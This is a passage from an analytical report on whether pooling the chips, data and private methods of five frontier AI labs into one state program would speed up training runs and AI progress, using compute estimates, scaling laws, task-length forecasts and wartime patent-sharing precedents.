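OpenAI would get a larger training run by using a third of its own chips than by merging with four rivals and using 5.6 percent of the combined fleet. Merging would multiply the size of the run by 3.5 at most, while raising the share from 5.6 percent to a third would multiply it by six. Doing both would produce a run about 20 times the size of Grok 4's.

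Using a third of OpenAI's fleet for one run would probably have meant linking several sites, but a smaller increase wouldn't have. Lee calculated that Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Atlanta could do about 70 runs of GPT-4's size in the 90 to 100 days that the original took. A single run with that much compute would be about three times the size of Grok 4's.

A lab can also enlarge a run without a merger by training for longer. Epoch AI finds that longer training times account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. But a lab that starts later can use better chips and methods, so a very long run risks being out of date before it ends.

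Dean's compute forecast for *AI 2027* shows how much allocation matters. In April 2025, Dean expected the leading lab to average 1 million H100e over the year, and OpenAI averaged about 0.9 million. Dean also expected the leading lab to use 40 percent of its compute for training runs and to finish a 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP run by February 2026. Several months after that date, the largest known run was one-eighth that size. The fleet grew about as fast as Dean expected, so a shortage of chips can't explain the difference.

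Secrecy could explain some of it, because Epoch AI has little information about the training compute of closed models released since early 2025. If the labs have already done larger runs than are publicly known, they have less room to increase the size of their runs than this comparison suggests.

### Why the labs keep their runs small

GPT-5 is the best-documented case of a lab choosing a smaller run while its fleet was growing. OpenAI's spending on R&D compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, yet GPT-5 very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this mainly to a change in post-training.

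Until late 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Then they found ways to train models to reason through problems, which made extra post-training unusually valuable. Epoch AI estimates that developers using the new methods could match earlier performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining. In its example, a developer that would have spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could cut pretraining to $20 million and keep post-training at $2 million.

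OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. But it would have had to test them on that model first, and tests on larger models take longer and use more chips. It also needed more high-quality post-training data, which takes time to design and collect. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding, and customers had been expecting GPT-5 since late 2023. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI did as much post-training as it could on a smaller model and then released it.

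A merger would have helped with only some of this. More chips would have let OpenAI run more tests at once but wouldn't have produced the data. The incentive to keep runs small was also partly temporary. Post-training was growing so fast that it would soon use as much compute as pretraining, and Epoch AI predicted before GPT-6's release that the model would probably take more compute to train than GPT-4.5.

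Inference is harder to cut because it brings in revenue. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (April 2026) reported that the industry wasn't buying enough compute to meet demand, even with record spending. A lab that moves chips from inference to training must turn away customers, who can go to a competitor.

Larger models also cost more to serve. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about 70 percent of its revenue on inference while GPT-5 was its main model. If OpenAI had done a training run ten times as large, and had split the extra compute evenly between a bigger model and more data, the model would have had about 3.2 times as many parameters. Each answer would then have cost about 3.2 times as much to produce, and at the same prices and usage, inference would have cost more than twice OpenAI's revenue. A lab can reduce this cost by distillation, training a smaller model to imitate the large one,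 so serving costs alone probably wouldn't stop a lab from doing the larger run.

A failed run on this scale would be very expensive. At $2 an hour per H100e, using OpenAI's whole fleet for 100 days would cost about $8.4 billion, before counting lost sales. That is half of what OpenAI spent on cloud computing in 2025. Grok 4's training run cost around $500 million.

A large run also doesn't guarantee a leading model. Epoch AI notes that most of the best models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times GPT-4's compute. Meta used more than that for Llama 4 Behemoth, which didn't clearly outperform its competitors' best models.

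### What a state program might do differently

If the program divided its compute among kinds of work as the labs do now, it would have 3.5 times as much for each kind as OpenAI has. Its largest training run would be 3.5 times as large as OpenAI's, and it would have to serve the customers of all five labs.

The program could save compute by ending duplicated experiments. Suppose every lab uses half its compute for R&D, and 90 percent of that for work other than final runs. The five labs together would then have had about 2.8 million H100e on this work at the end of 2025. If they were all doing the same experiments, the program could keep only OpenAI's share of that compute on them and free about 2 million H100e, a third of the pooled fleet. That would be enough for a run of 10²⁸ FLOP.

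The saving would be smaller, because the labs don't all test the same ideas, and independent attempts have some value even when they overlap. Results from experiments on one lab's model also don't always apply to another's.

Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle how much a developer saves when others have already found out what works. Of the two smaller companies, MiniMax spent a larger share on final runs than OpenAI did, as one would expect of a company that could copy the leaders, but Z.ai's share was close to OpenAI's.

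Cutting service to the public would free more chips than ending duplication. If the labs stopped serving customers entirely, the program could use about half the fleet for a 100-day run of about 1.6 × 10²⁸ FLOP without taking chips from R&D. But around a billion OpenAI users would lose access, as would businesses that had built products on the labs' models. Outside a war, rationing seems more likely, perhaps with free users losing access first.

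Some of the released chips would also go back to running models, because post-training and AI systems that do research both need a great deal of inference. A state program would therefore probably have more compute for its largest run than a private lab would, but far less than the whole fleet.

### Why a much larger run needs trial runs first

Developers can't just reuse their last model's settings on ten times as many chips. The best learning rate (how far each step changes the weights) depends on the model's size. Some faults appear only in large runs, such as rounding errors that build up and suddenly make the model worse. A new method that works well in a small model may not help a large one.

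A lab tries a design at several sizes, fits a curve to the results, and uses the curve to predict how the full-size model will perform. If a trial falls short of the prediction, the researchers look for the cause and try again. A larger fleet lets them test many designs of the same size at the same time, but they have to see the results at one size before planning the next.

More chips can't shorten each trial indefinitely either, because training steps must run one after another and larger batches eventually stop reducing the number of steps needed.

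A merged program's whole-fleet run of 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP would be about 60 times the size of Grok 4's run. If the program first did one trial run of 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, about halfway between the two on a log scale, the trial would use about a fifth of the pooled fleet for 60 days. If researchers then needed another month to study the results, the final run would start three months late. OpenAI's compute would grow by about 40 percent in that time at its recent rate.

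A private lab would need similar trials before a run of that size, but it would reach that size gradually, and each model it released would serve as a trial for the next. The merged program would have its extra chips immediately but would have to wait for a trial before using them for a record run. It could skip the trial, but it would risk wasting about $29 billion of compute if the run failed.

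### Whether more experiments would be worth more than a larger run

A merged program might make faster progress by using its extra chips for experiments. The extra chips become more important as AI systems take over research, because these systems could design far more experiments than a lab has chips to run.

Economists ask whether research labor and compute are substitutes or complements. If they are substitutes, a team with few chips can still make progress by choosing its experiments more carefully. If they are complements, extra researchers, human or AI, soon run out of useful work without more compute.

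Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily AI labs can substitute labor for compute. They used data from 2014 to 2024 on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese lab DeepSeek to see how compute per employee changed as chips became cheaper relative to salaries. The elasticity of substitution is above 1 for substitutes and below 1 for complements. Their basic model gave an elasticity of 2.58, which implies that a lab could replace compute with labor quite easily.

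Their other model measures compute by the number of experiments it allows near the size of the latest models:

near-frontier experiments = x × research compute ÷ training compute

Here x stands for how much researchers can learn from smaller trials. If a trial a thousandth of the full size is just as informative, x is 1,000. This model gave an elasticity of −0.10. A negative elasticity makes no economic sense, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

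The formula implies that if a merged program has 3.5 times the compute and makes its training run 3.5 times as large, it can do no more near-frontier experiments than before, because each experiment is larger too. If it keeps the run at its old size, it can do at least 3.5 times as many.

The second estimate is doubtful because Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute and assumed that every lab always used a third as much for research as for training. This implies that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, and they warn that the result could be "badly wrong". In Denain and Wu's later estimate for OpenAI, by contrast, R&D outside final training runs cost about nine times as much as the final runs. Whitfill and Wu's whole analysis also rests on only 27 observations.

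Work published in 2026 hasn't settled this question. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) finds the evidence mixed. The limited data suggest that AI research can't keep accelerating through better software alone if experiments must grow in proportion to frontier training runs, but nobody knows whether they must. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats compute for experiments, for training and for running AI researchers as separate limits, so a program could have plenty of one and too little of another. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models only the compute that runs AI researchers and leaves the division among the three uses to future research.

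A merged program could free chips for a giant run if its AI researchers' labor could replace experiments, but Dean expects experiments to take a larger share of compute. In the compute forecast for *AI 2027*, the leading lab's share for experiments rises from 4 percent in 2024 to 35 percent in late 2027, because AI researchers become plentiful while experiment compute remains scarce. The share for training runs falls to 20 percent, nearly all of it for post-training, which leaves about 1 percent of the lab's compute for pretraining. Dean calls these numbers a best guess. If they are even roughly right, the managers of a merged program would have good reason to turn down a record pretraining run, even with enough chips for it.

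## How much time a tenfold jump in training compute buys

If private training runs keep growing four- or fivefold a year, a program that suddenly had ten times the compute for a run would reach that size 17 to 20 months early. Pooling the five labs' fleets would give a smaller jump, which would save nine to eleven months. The resulting model's capabilities would arrive early by less time than the run itself, because developers improve their methods every year and an earlier run would have to use older ones.

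### Converting compute into years

The conversion asks how long ordinary growth would take to produce the same increase:

years gained = ln(multiple of compute) ÷ ln(annual growth factor)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. For a tenfold jump at fourfold annual growth, the formula gives 2.30 ÷ 1.39, or about 1.7 years. The same calculation with a factor of four or five instead of ten gives about one year, which is Berg and Ho's figure for consolidation.

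| Increase in training compute | Years gained at 5× growth | At 4× | At 3× | At 2.5× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9-fold (the three labs that rely mainly on Nvidia chips) | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 2.6-fold (all five labs, projected for the end of 2026) | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| 3.5-fold (all five labs, end of 2025) | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| Tenfold | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 2.5 |

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a range of four- to sixfold. Growth could well slow in future. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter is growing only 2.5-fold a year, and Epoch AI notes that the top labs' growth will depend much more directly on chip production once they have most of the world's chips. If growth slows, private labs would need more years to match a merged program's tenfold jump.

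The program can merge the labs only once, so the gain doesn't repeat, and each month the merger takes reduces it. If a 3.5-fold jump in compute would bring a run forward by 11 months and the merger takes six, the program starts a run of that size only five months early. New chips would arrive during those six months, so the program could make its first run larger than planned and regain some of its lead in compute. But it couldn't regain any research time lost to the merger.

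### What a larger run adds to a model

Scaling laws are formulas that predict a model's loss (its prediction error) from the size of the training run. Researchers at DeepMind published the best-known one in 2022, named after their Chinchilla model:

loss = 1.69 + 406 ÷ N^0.34 + 411 ÷ D^0.28

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens of training data. The 1.69 is error that no amount of training removes, because text is partly unpredictable. The other two terms shrink as the model and its data grow. As compute grows, a developer gets the lowest loss by increasing both at about the same rate. Since compute is proportional to N × D, the best use of ten times the compute is about 3.2 times as many parameters and 3.2 times as much data.

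Suppose a lab used the compute of Grok 4's run entirely for pretraining, with 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb. The model would have about 2 trillion parameters and be trained on about 41 trillion tokens, and the formula gives a loss of 1.78. With ten times the compute, the loss falls to 1.75. This removes 29 percent of the error that training can remove, but nobody can tell from this what the better model would be able to do. These estimates also apply the formula to runs much larger than those DeepMind fitted it to.

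Data could limit the gain. If the lab had no more text and spent all the extra compute on a bigger model, the loss would fall only a little over half as far as it would if the data grew too. A merged program would need 3.2 times the data at once. That is about 15 months of growth, since training datasets have grown about 2.5-fold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Merging the labs wouldn't supply that much, because their collections of public text probably overlap heavily. The program could reuse text or generate artificial data. Improving the data might also help more than adding to it, since Epoch AI suggests that most of the progress researchers credit to new algorithms may come from better data.

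The Chinchilla formula covers only pretraining. In reinforcement learning, more compute lets a model make more attempts at its tasks, but the model learns little from tasks it always solves or always fails. A program with ten times the compute would therefore need many more tasks that are suitably difficult and can be graded reliably.

### What tests of capability show

Epoch AI combines many test results into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't use reasoning. As far as outsiders know, training compute didn't start growing faster then, so the new methods probably explain most of the difference.

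Another measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It estimates the length of software tasks, in time taken by skilled people, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. This length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Training compute grew and methods improved steadily over the same years, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, separated the two by comparing models that a developer had trained with the same methods but different amounts of compute. They used Meta's Llama 3.1 family and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family. Some of the task lengths came from direct tests and others from estimates based on benchmark scores. The result was a power law:

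task length ∝ (training compute)^0.454

A model trained with ten times the compute can handle tasks 2.8 times as long, for example 28 hours instead of 10. With 3.5 times the compute, it can handle tasks 1.8 times as long. If task length doubles every seven months, the tenfold jump equals about 11 months of progress, well short of the 17 to 20 months by which the training run is early.

The evidence for this exponent is fairly thin. It comes from 30 data points and two families of openly available models, all much less capable than today's best. The gains also showed signs of leveling off for the largest models. If they do level off, a record-size training run would add less than these figures suggest.

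Whitfill and colleagues used their model to estimate how long a slowdown in compute growth would delay AI progress. In 2025, OpenAI expected its spending on compute to keep growing at close to the earlier rate until about 2028 and more slowly after that. On that path, they project that AI will complete month-long tasks with 50 percent reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 if growth didn't slow. For 80 percent reliability, the delay is seven years. In their model, halving the growth of compute halves the rate of progress, or reduces it by about 45 percent if the number of researchers keeps growing as before.

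These delays are much longer than the time a merger could save. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), notes that long-range forecasts depend much more on the doubling time than on one-time gains. In its example, going from the 39-minute tasks that OpenAI's o1 could do to month-long tasks takes about eight doublings, or 4.8 years. Multiplying training compute by ten would save 11 months of that, while halving the doubling time would save 2.4 years. A merger that slowed investment in chips could therefore cause a net delay.

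### Why better methods make the lead shorter

Effective compute also grows through better methods, so gains in efficiency belong in the conversion:

years of progress gained = ln(multiple of compute) ÷ [ln(growth in training compute) + ln(growth in efficiency)]

Epoch AI estimates that efficiency grows about threefold a year. With training compute growing fivefold a year, effective compute grows 15-fold, so a tenfold jump equals about 10 months of growth. A private lab would need 17 months to reach that much training compute, but only 10 to match the resulting model's capability, because its methods would improve in the meantime.

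The International AI Safety Report estimates that efficiency grows two- to sixfold a year, and *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain AI, cites estimates from three- to 60-fold. If training compute also grows fivefold a year, a tenfold jump would be worth 12 months of progress at the twofold rate and about five at the 60-fold rate.

The gains from better methods may depend on the size of the run, though. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88 percent of the efficiency gains it estimates between 2017 and 2023 to two changes that help more at larger scale, the switch to the transformer (the design behind today's language models) and the Chinchilla rule for balancing parameters and data. If recent methods also help more at larger scale, the calculation above understates the value of a giant run.

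More compute for experiments would also speed up the search for better methods. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, a larger training run alone brings about half the eventual benefit of extra compute, and the experiments bring the other half over months. A program with ten times the compute for both would eventually gain the full 17 months. The model probably overstates what chips alone would achieve, because it assumes that compute for experiments is the only limit on finding better methods.

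Falling prices also suggest that a lead in compute can lose its value quickly. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimated for Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question. At the 13-fold rate, a developer who waits 11 months can reach a given score for a tenth of what it costs now.

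This is the price of running models, so it doesn't belong in the formula for training. It also reflects changes in profit margins. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found a slower fall of five- to tenfold a year. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) found that the price per completed task had stopped falling, because reasoning models use so many more tokens. But the cost of matching an older model clearly falls fast, and a merged program's first giant model would lose its advantage as it became cheaper to match.

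### Faster progress at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 times when other labs' models are included. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change. It tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

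*nostalgebraist's Shortform* questions that explanation. It notes that OpenAI's progress also sped up about twofold in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and suggests that Anthropic may just have got the same boost from reinforcement learning a year later. That would be a one-time change of method rather than AI speeding up its own development.

When progress is twice as fast, a given jump in compute is worth half as much calendar time. A tenfold jump is worth about seven months of progress at 1.4 times the old pace, and about five months at twice the old pace. The length of tasks that AI models can complete also suggests that progress has sped up. *METR Time Horizons* reports that this length has doubled about every 3.5 months for recent models.

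| Measure | 3.5-fold jump | Tenfold jump |
|---|---|---|
| How early the run is, with training compute growing fivefold a year | 9 months | 17 months |
| Progress in effective compute, with efficiency growing threefold a year | 6 months | 10 months |
| The same, if progress is twice as fast | 3 months | 5 months |
| Progress in task length, doubling every 7 months | 6 months | 11 months |
| Progress in task length, doubling every 3.5 months | 3 months | 5 months |

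### Why a jump could be worth more once AI does research

The table covers only a larger training run. A merged program could also use its chips to run AI systems that do research, in which case the date of the merger matters.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ (research labor)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

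With the same human staff, 3.5 times the R&D compute makes software progress about 1.8 times as fast. If AI systems supply the labor and their number grows in proportion to the compute, progress is 3.5 times as fast. In practice the gain would be smaller, because more researchers don't produce proportionally more results. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic would have expanded its R&D compute to keep up with its AI-assisted researchers, and calculates that AI's own share of the acceleration then falls below half. If so, extra chips already matter more at Anthropic than METR's 80 percent figure suggests.

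In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) emphasizes labor instead. Cotra estimates that AI has to speed up researchers' work about tenfold to double the overall pace of progress, because better methods are only one part of effective compute and labor is only one input to better methods. Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about 12-fold. A lab whose researchers work that much faster probably needs more compute to test ideas than it did before.

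*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) offers a way to estimate how much timing matters. It models the period from when AI can automate coding to when it surpasses top experts in every field. In the model, quadrupling research compute doubles the pace of progress, and research becomes ten times as productive over the period. The period lasts about 18 months, but half of the progress comes in the last three.

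If a merged program had 3.5 times the research compute from the start, the same equations give about 12 months instead of 18. When the program finished, a private lab on the original schedule would be less than a third of the way along, so a merger just as AI begins to automate research would bring a large lead in capability even though it saved only six months. A merger at the halfway point would save little more than a month. These results depend on assumed values, particularly the tenfold rise in productivity, and the extra compute in this calculation goes to research in general, not to one giant run.

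### Training for longer instead

Labs have also been enlarging their runs by training for longer. Epoch AI finds that training times have grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. Extending a run from 100 days to nine months gives 2.7 times the compute, slightly more than the 2.6-fold gain projected for a merger at the end of 2026.

Beyond about nine months, a lab would do better to start later with newer chips and methods. With efficiency growing threefold a year and the performance of chips per dollar growing 1.35-fold, the best length is:

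1 ÷ [ln(3) + ln(1.35)] ≈ 0.71 years, or 8.6 months

Epoch AI's range is 6 to 14 months. If methods improved twice as fast, the best length would fall to less than five months.

Epoch AI also thinks a lab could, with some engineering effort, add new chips during a run. If its fleet grew fourfold a year and it kept adding chips to the run, it could do 3.5 times the computation of a 100-day run in about eight months. A merged program would finish a run of that size only about five months sooner. The longer run would tie up the lab's chips for more time, leaving fewer for experiments and customers.

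On current trends, training times will reach the nine-month limit around 2027, though Epoch AI gives a range of 2025 to 2029. After that, labs could enlarge their runs only by using more or better chips. Annual growth in training compute would fall from fivefold to about 3.6-fold, so a 3.5-fold jump from pooling would bring a run forward by almost a year instead of nine months.

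## What sharing the labs' private methods would add

Each lab has unpublished methods, and a merged program could combine the best of them to train a better model on the same hardware. This would raise a run's effective compute but not its size. The gain would probably be no more than a factor of two or three, because the labs tend to learn or rediscover each other's methods within months.

### How a method counts as compute

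Researchers measure a method's value by the compute it saves. If a new method lets a lab match its old model with a third of the compute, the method has a multiplier of 3, and a run of 10²⁷ FLOP that uses it has an effective compute of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. "Method" here covers the model's design, the training settings, and the choice and cleaning of data. Labs have also used effective compute to decide when to run safety tests. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) reports that OpenAI's safety framework called for new tests each time effective compute doubled, while Anthropic waited for a fourfold increase and Google DeepMind for a sixfold one.

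Nobody knows precisely how fast multipliers grow. The threefold annual gain used so far is for pretraining. In an informal essay, Epoch AI gives a best guess of tenfold a year once post-training is included, with an 80 percent range of 2 to 50. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) reached a similar median by looking for models that matched earlier ones with less compute. But individual results ranged from twofold to 400-fold, and the paper calls the approach unreliable. Anthropic's Dario Amodei guessed about fourfold in 2025. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, which quotes Amodei, argues that several estimates that seem to agree measure different things, since some are for training models and others for running them.

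### How overlap limits the gain

The post *A small observation about the AI arms race* argues that if the top labs publish little and guard their secrets well, their combined insights might produce much more capable models than any one lab's. Capabilities could then rise unusually fast if the labs decided to cooperate.

The size of the gain depends on how many methods the labs already have in common. Suppose labs A and B have equal numbers of chips, and each has unpublished methods with a total multiplier of 4. If gains from different methods multiply, then:

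combined multiplier = A's multiplier × B's multiplier ÷ multiplier of the methods both have

| Overlap | Multiplier of the methods both have | Combined multiplier | Gain over one lab, from methods alone | Gain over one lab, with chips pooled too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 4 | 4 | None | 2-fold |
| Partial | 2 | 8 | 2-fold | 4-fold |
| None | 1 | 16 | 4-fold | 8-fold |

In practice the gains don't fully multiply, because two methods may fix the same weakness. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* measured several improvements one at a time and then together. The separate gains multiplied to 21.7x, but the combined gain was 7.9x.

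Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, found a similar shortfall. They chose a published training recipe and a public dataset to represent each stage of progress from 2019 to 2025, then trained small models on different combinations of the two. Better data gave a multiplier of 12.0 and better recipes gave 3.7. If these gains multiplied, the total would be 44-fold, but the joint gain was about 15-fold over the six years, or 1.57-fold a year.

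In both experiments, the combined gain was about 70 percent of what multiplication predicts, measured on a log scale. If combining two labs' methods led to a similar loss, the gain from methods in the table would fall from 4 to about 2.5 with no overlap, and from 2 to about 1.6 with partial overlap.

### How long the labs' secrets last

The speed at which methods spread sets another limit. If rivals would learn or rediscover everything a lab knows within six months, sharing it all today gives a merged program at most six months of progress in methods:

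largest gain from sharing = (annual growth in efficiency)^(months that secrets last ÷ 12)

| Annual growth in efficiency | Secrets last 3 months | Secrets last 6 months | Secrets last 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1.2 | 1.4 | 2 |
| 3-fold | 1.3 | 1.7 | 3 |
| 10-fold | 1.8 | 3.2 | 10 |

If secrets last six months, sharing them brings a gain of at most 1.7-fold or 3.2-fold at the two middle growth rates. If training compute also grows fivefold a year, that gain equals two to four months of overall progress, compared with about six months for the 3.5-fold gain from pooling chips.

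Important methods seem to spread within months. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that several labs released reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1, some trained with several times less compute. It also reports, secondhand, that Anthropic reproduced the idea about two weeks after OpenAI announced it. Within seven months, and with little public information, a small academic team came fairly close to matching DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Knowing that something is possible probably helps a lot, because a lab can then commit to an approach it might otherwise have dropped.

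Researchers also take ideas with them when they change jobs. They can't legally take a former employer's code, but they are likely to remember which experiments failed. In June 2026, Noam Shazeer, who co-led Google's Gemini models and had helped develop the "mixture of experts" design, in which only part of a model processes each piece of text, left for OpenAI (Moyo, 2026, *OpenAI hires Google AI chief Noam Shazeer*).

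A lab can learn from a rival's product by training on its answers. Epoch AI thinks this could cut the compute a lab needs by a factor of several, though probably not ten. It doubts that copying methods favors labs with little compute, since the big labs can copy them too. Because the big labs copy one another, much of the sharing that a merger between them would bring has already happened.

The labs' models are also very close in quality. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the best models from Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI were within 22 points of each other on Arena, where people vote between two models' answers. At that gap, people would prefer the top model's answer to the fourth's about 53 percent of the time. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) notes that GPT-4 led Epoch's capabilities index for about a year after its release in March 2023. Since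 February 2024 the lead has changed hands 17 times, and The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* puts the median stay at the top at about seven weeks. Epoch AI finds that even open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by only four months on average in 2026.

But two labs with equally good models can have quite different private methods. In the example above, A and B are equally efficient whether their methods overlap completely or not at all. Close scores show that no lab is far ahead, but they are much weaker evidence about how much the labs could gain from each other.

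### How much of a lab's performance comes from its own methods

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate the effect of a lab's own methods from the effects of compute and shared progress. They compared the scores of 809 models, released from late 2022 to early 2025, on a broad knowledge test with each model's training compute, release date and developer. Compute explained 80 to 90 percent of the performance of the best models. Among smaller models, some developers were up to 61 times as efficient as others.

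Their main regression implies that xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google differed in efficiency by only slightly more than a factor of two. When the regression is limited to the major developers' larger models, the gap is six- to sevenfold. Both estimates have large margins of error. If the wider gap is real, the least efficient lab would gain a lot from a merger. But the program would presumably start from the most efficient lab's methods, and it would improve on them only where the other labs know something that lab doesn't.

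The study probably overstates the contribution of compute. For closed models it relied on one website's guesses, which put GPT-4.5 at about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, eight times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4's run. It also leaves out reasoning models, where methods have recently mattered most. Mertens and colleagues think their results suggest that methods spread more slowly than people often assume, because some developers stayed more efficient than others throughout the period. Sharing methods that would otherwise never leak would add to the gains in the table above.

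### What kinds of methods are worth sharing

The biggest known gains in efficiency came from the transformer and the Chinchilla rule, which everyone already has because Google's researchers published both. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* traced the gains to those two changes, but it could not assess methods that labs have kept private.

It does suggest that some methods would be worth more to a merged program than to the lab that invented them. An earlier study, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), assumed that each improvement saves the same factor of compute at every scale, because letting the factor vary with scale hardly improved the fit to its data. In the newer experiments, the transformer's advantage over an older design called an LSTM grew with scale. The LSTM needed about six times as much compute as the transformer at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as much at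 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. A lab with few chips could have a method like this without knowing its value, since it would look unimpressive in small trials. The evidence is weak, though, because the experiments used less than 10¹⁸ FLOP and the conclusions about real models extend the trend about 100,000-fold.

Data may be the most useful thing to pool. The labs' collections of public text overlap, but OpenAI and Anthropic each spend billions of dollars on data and on practice tasks for reinforcement learning, according to Epoch AI. Where they bought different tasks, a merged program would have both sets. Patel and Han caution that selecting data carefully may matter less for large models, which have enough capacity to learn from almost anything useful.

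Patel and Han also argue that better model recipes helped mainly by making bigger runs possible at all. As runs grow, gradients can explode, memory can run out, and training can become impractically slow. Much research has gone into preventing these problems, and sharing the resulting methods could literally bring larger training runs sooner.

Sharing methods might have helped OpenAI recently. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all used the same base model, GPT-4o, and that for 18 months OpenAI's models improved through post-training alone. OpenAI has since fixed what SemiAnalysis calls its pretraining problems. If Google or Anthropic already knew the fix, a merger could have saved OpenAI many months. However, OpenAI trained the much larger GPT-4.5 during this period, so the problems can't have ruled out big runs.

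### Combining code, data and designs

A merged program would have to choose one lab's design and code as a base and add the other labs' methods to it, testing each addition on models of several sizes. Averaging the weights of the labs' existing models would produce nonsense, because the weights of differently designed models don't correspond to each other. The program would also need to convert the labs' data, because labs break text into tokens in different ways and store it in different formats.

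Encouragingly, Patel and Han found that a better recipe helped by roughly the same amount whichever dataset they used it with. Adding the effect of the recipe to the effect of the data explained 88 percent of the variation in test scores. But they used the same tokens for every model and trained only small ones.

Google has already tried a merger of this kind. In April 2023 it combined two large AI teams with "distinct cultures and code", according to Victor's *How Google is Planning to Beat OpenAI*. It released the first Gemini models about eight months later, in December. That time included training the models, so combining the code can't account for the whole delay. The two teams also already worked for the same company.

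A merged program could train a new model on the probabilities that each lab's best model gives to every possible next token, without first understanding how the labs had built their models. A model's owner can see these probabilities, which are much more informative than the finished answers that outsiders see. This method works best for making smaller models nearly as good as large ones, so it would do less for a record-size run. Epoch AI points out that even a lab that knew exactly how to reproduce a rival's new model would need perhaps three months to train it.

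### When governments made companies share methods

In 1917, as the United States entered the First World War, the government pressed aircraft makers to pool their patents. The Wright and Curtiss companies held the most important ones and had fought in court for years over methods of controlling a plane in flight. Members of the new Manufacturers Aircraft Association could use each other's patents for $200 a plane, most of which went to those two companies. American factories then built thousands of aircraft, but the main combat plane they sent to France, the DH-4, was a British design.

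The traditional account is that the pool ended a legal deadlock that had held the industry back. Ron Katznelson and John Howells disputed this in 2015, arguing that the patents hadn't stopped anyone from building planes and that the pool mainly helped the government, as the biggest buyer, pay lower royalties. Either way, patents are public, so the pool gave companies permission to use inventions they could already read about, whereas AI labs would have to reveal things their rivals don't know.

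Synthetic rubber is a closer comparison. In December 1941, with Japan about to cut off most of the US supply of natural rubber, Standard Oil of New Jersey and the four big tire companies agreed under government sponsorship to share patents and technical information. The government paid for the factories, and companies ran them using a common recipe. Production of general-purpose synthetic rubber rose from a few hundred tons in 1941 to about 70,000 tons a month in 1945.

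It is hard to say how much of this came from sharing, because the government was also spending heavily and German chemists had worked out the basic recipe before the war. The economist Robert Solo later argued that the program did little for invention, since a company that made a discovery had to hand it to its competitors. Defenders point to cold rubber, a harder-wearing type that the program introduced in the late 1940s. Sharing seems to have worked better for producing a known material in huge quantities than for finding new ones. This suggests that an AI program would gain more from sharing if it aimed at one very large training run with methods the labs already have than if it needed new methods every year.

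## Several competing research programs or one

A merged program could combine the labs' existing methods only once. After that it would have to find new ones, and if its leaders all favored the same idea, it might find them more slowly than five separate labs.

### Nelson's case for parallel research

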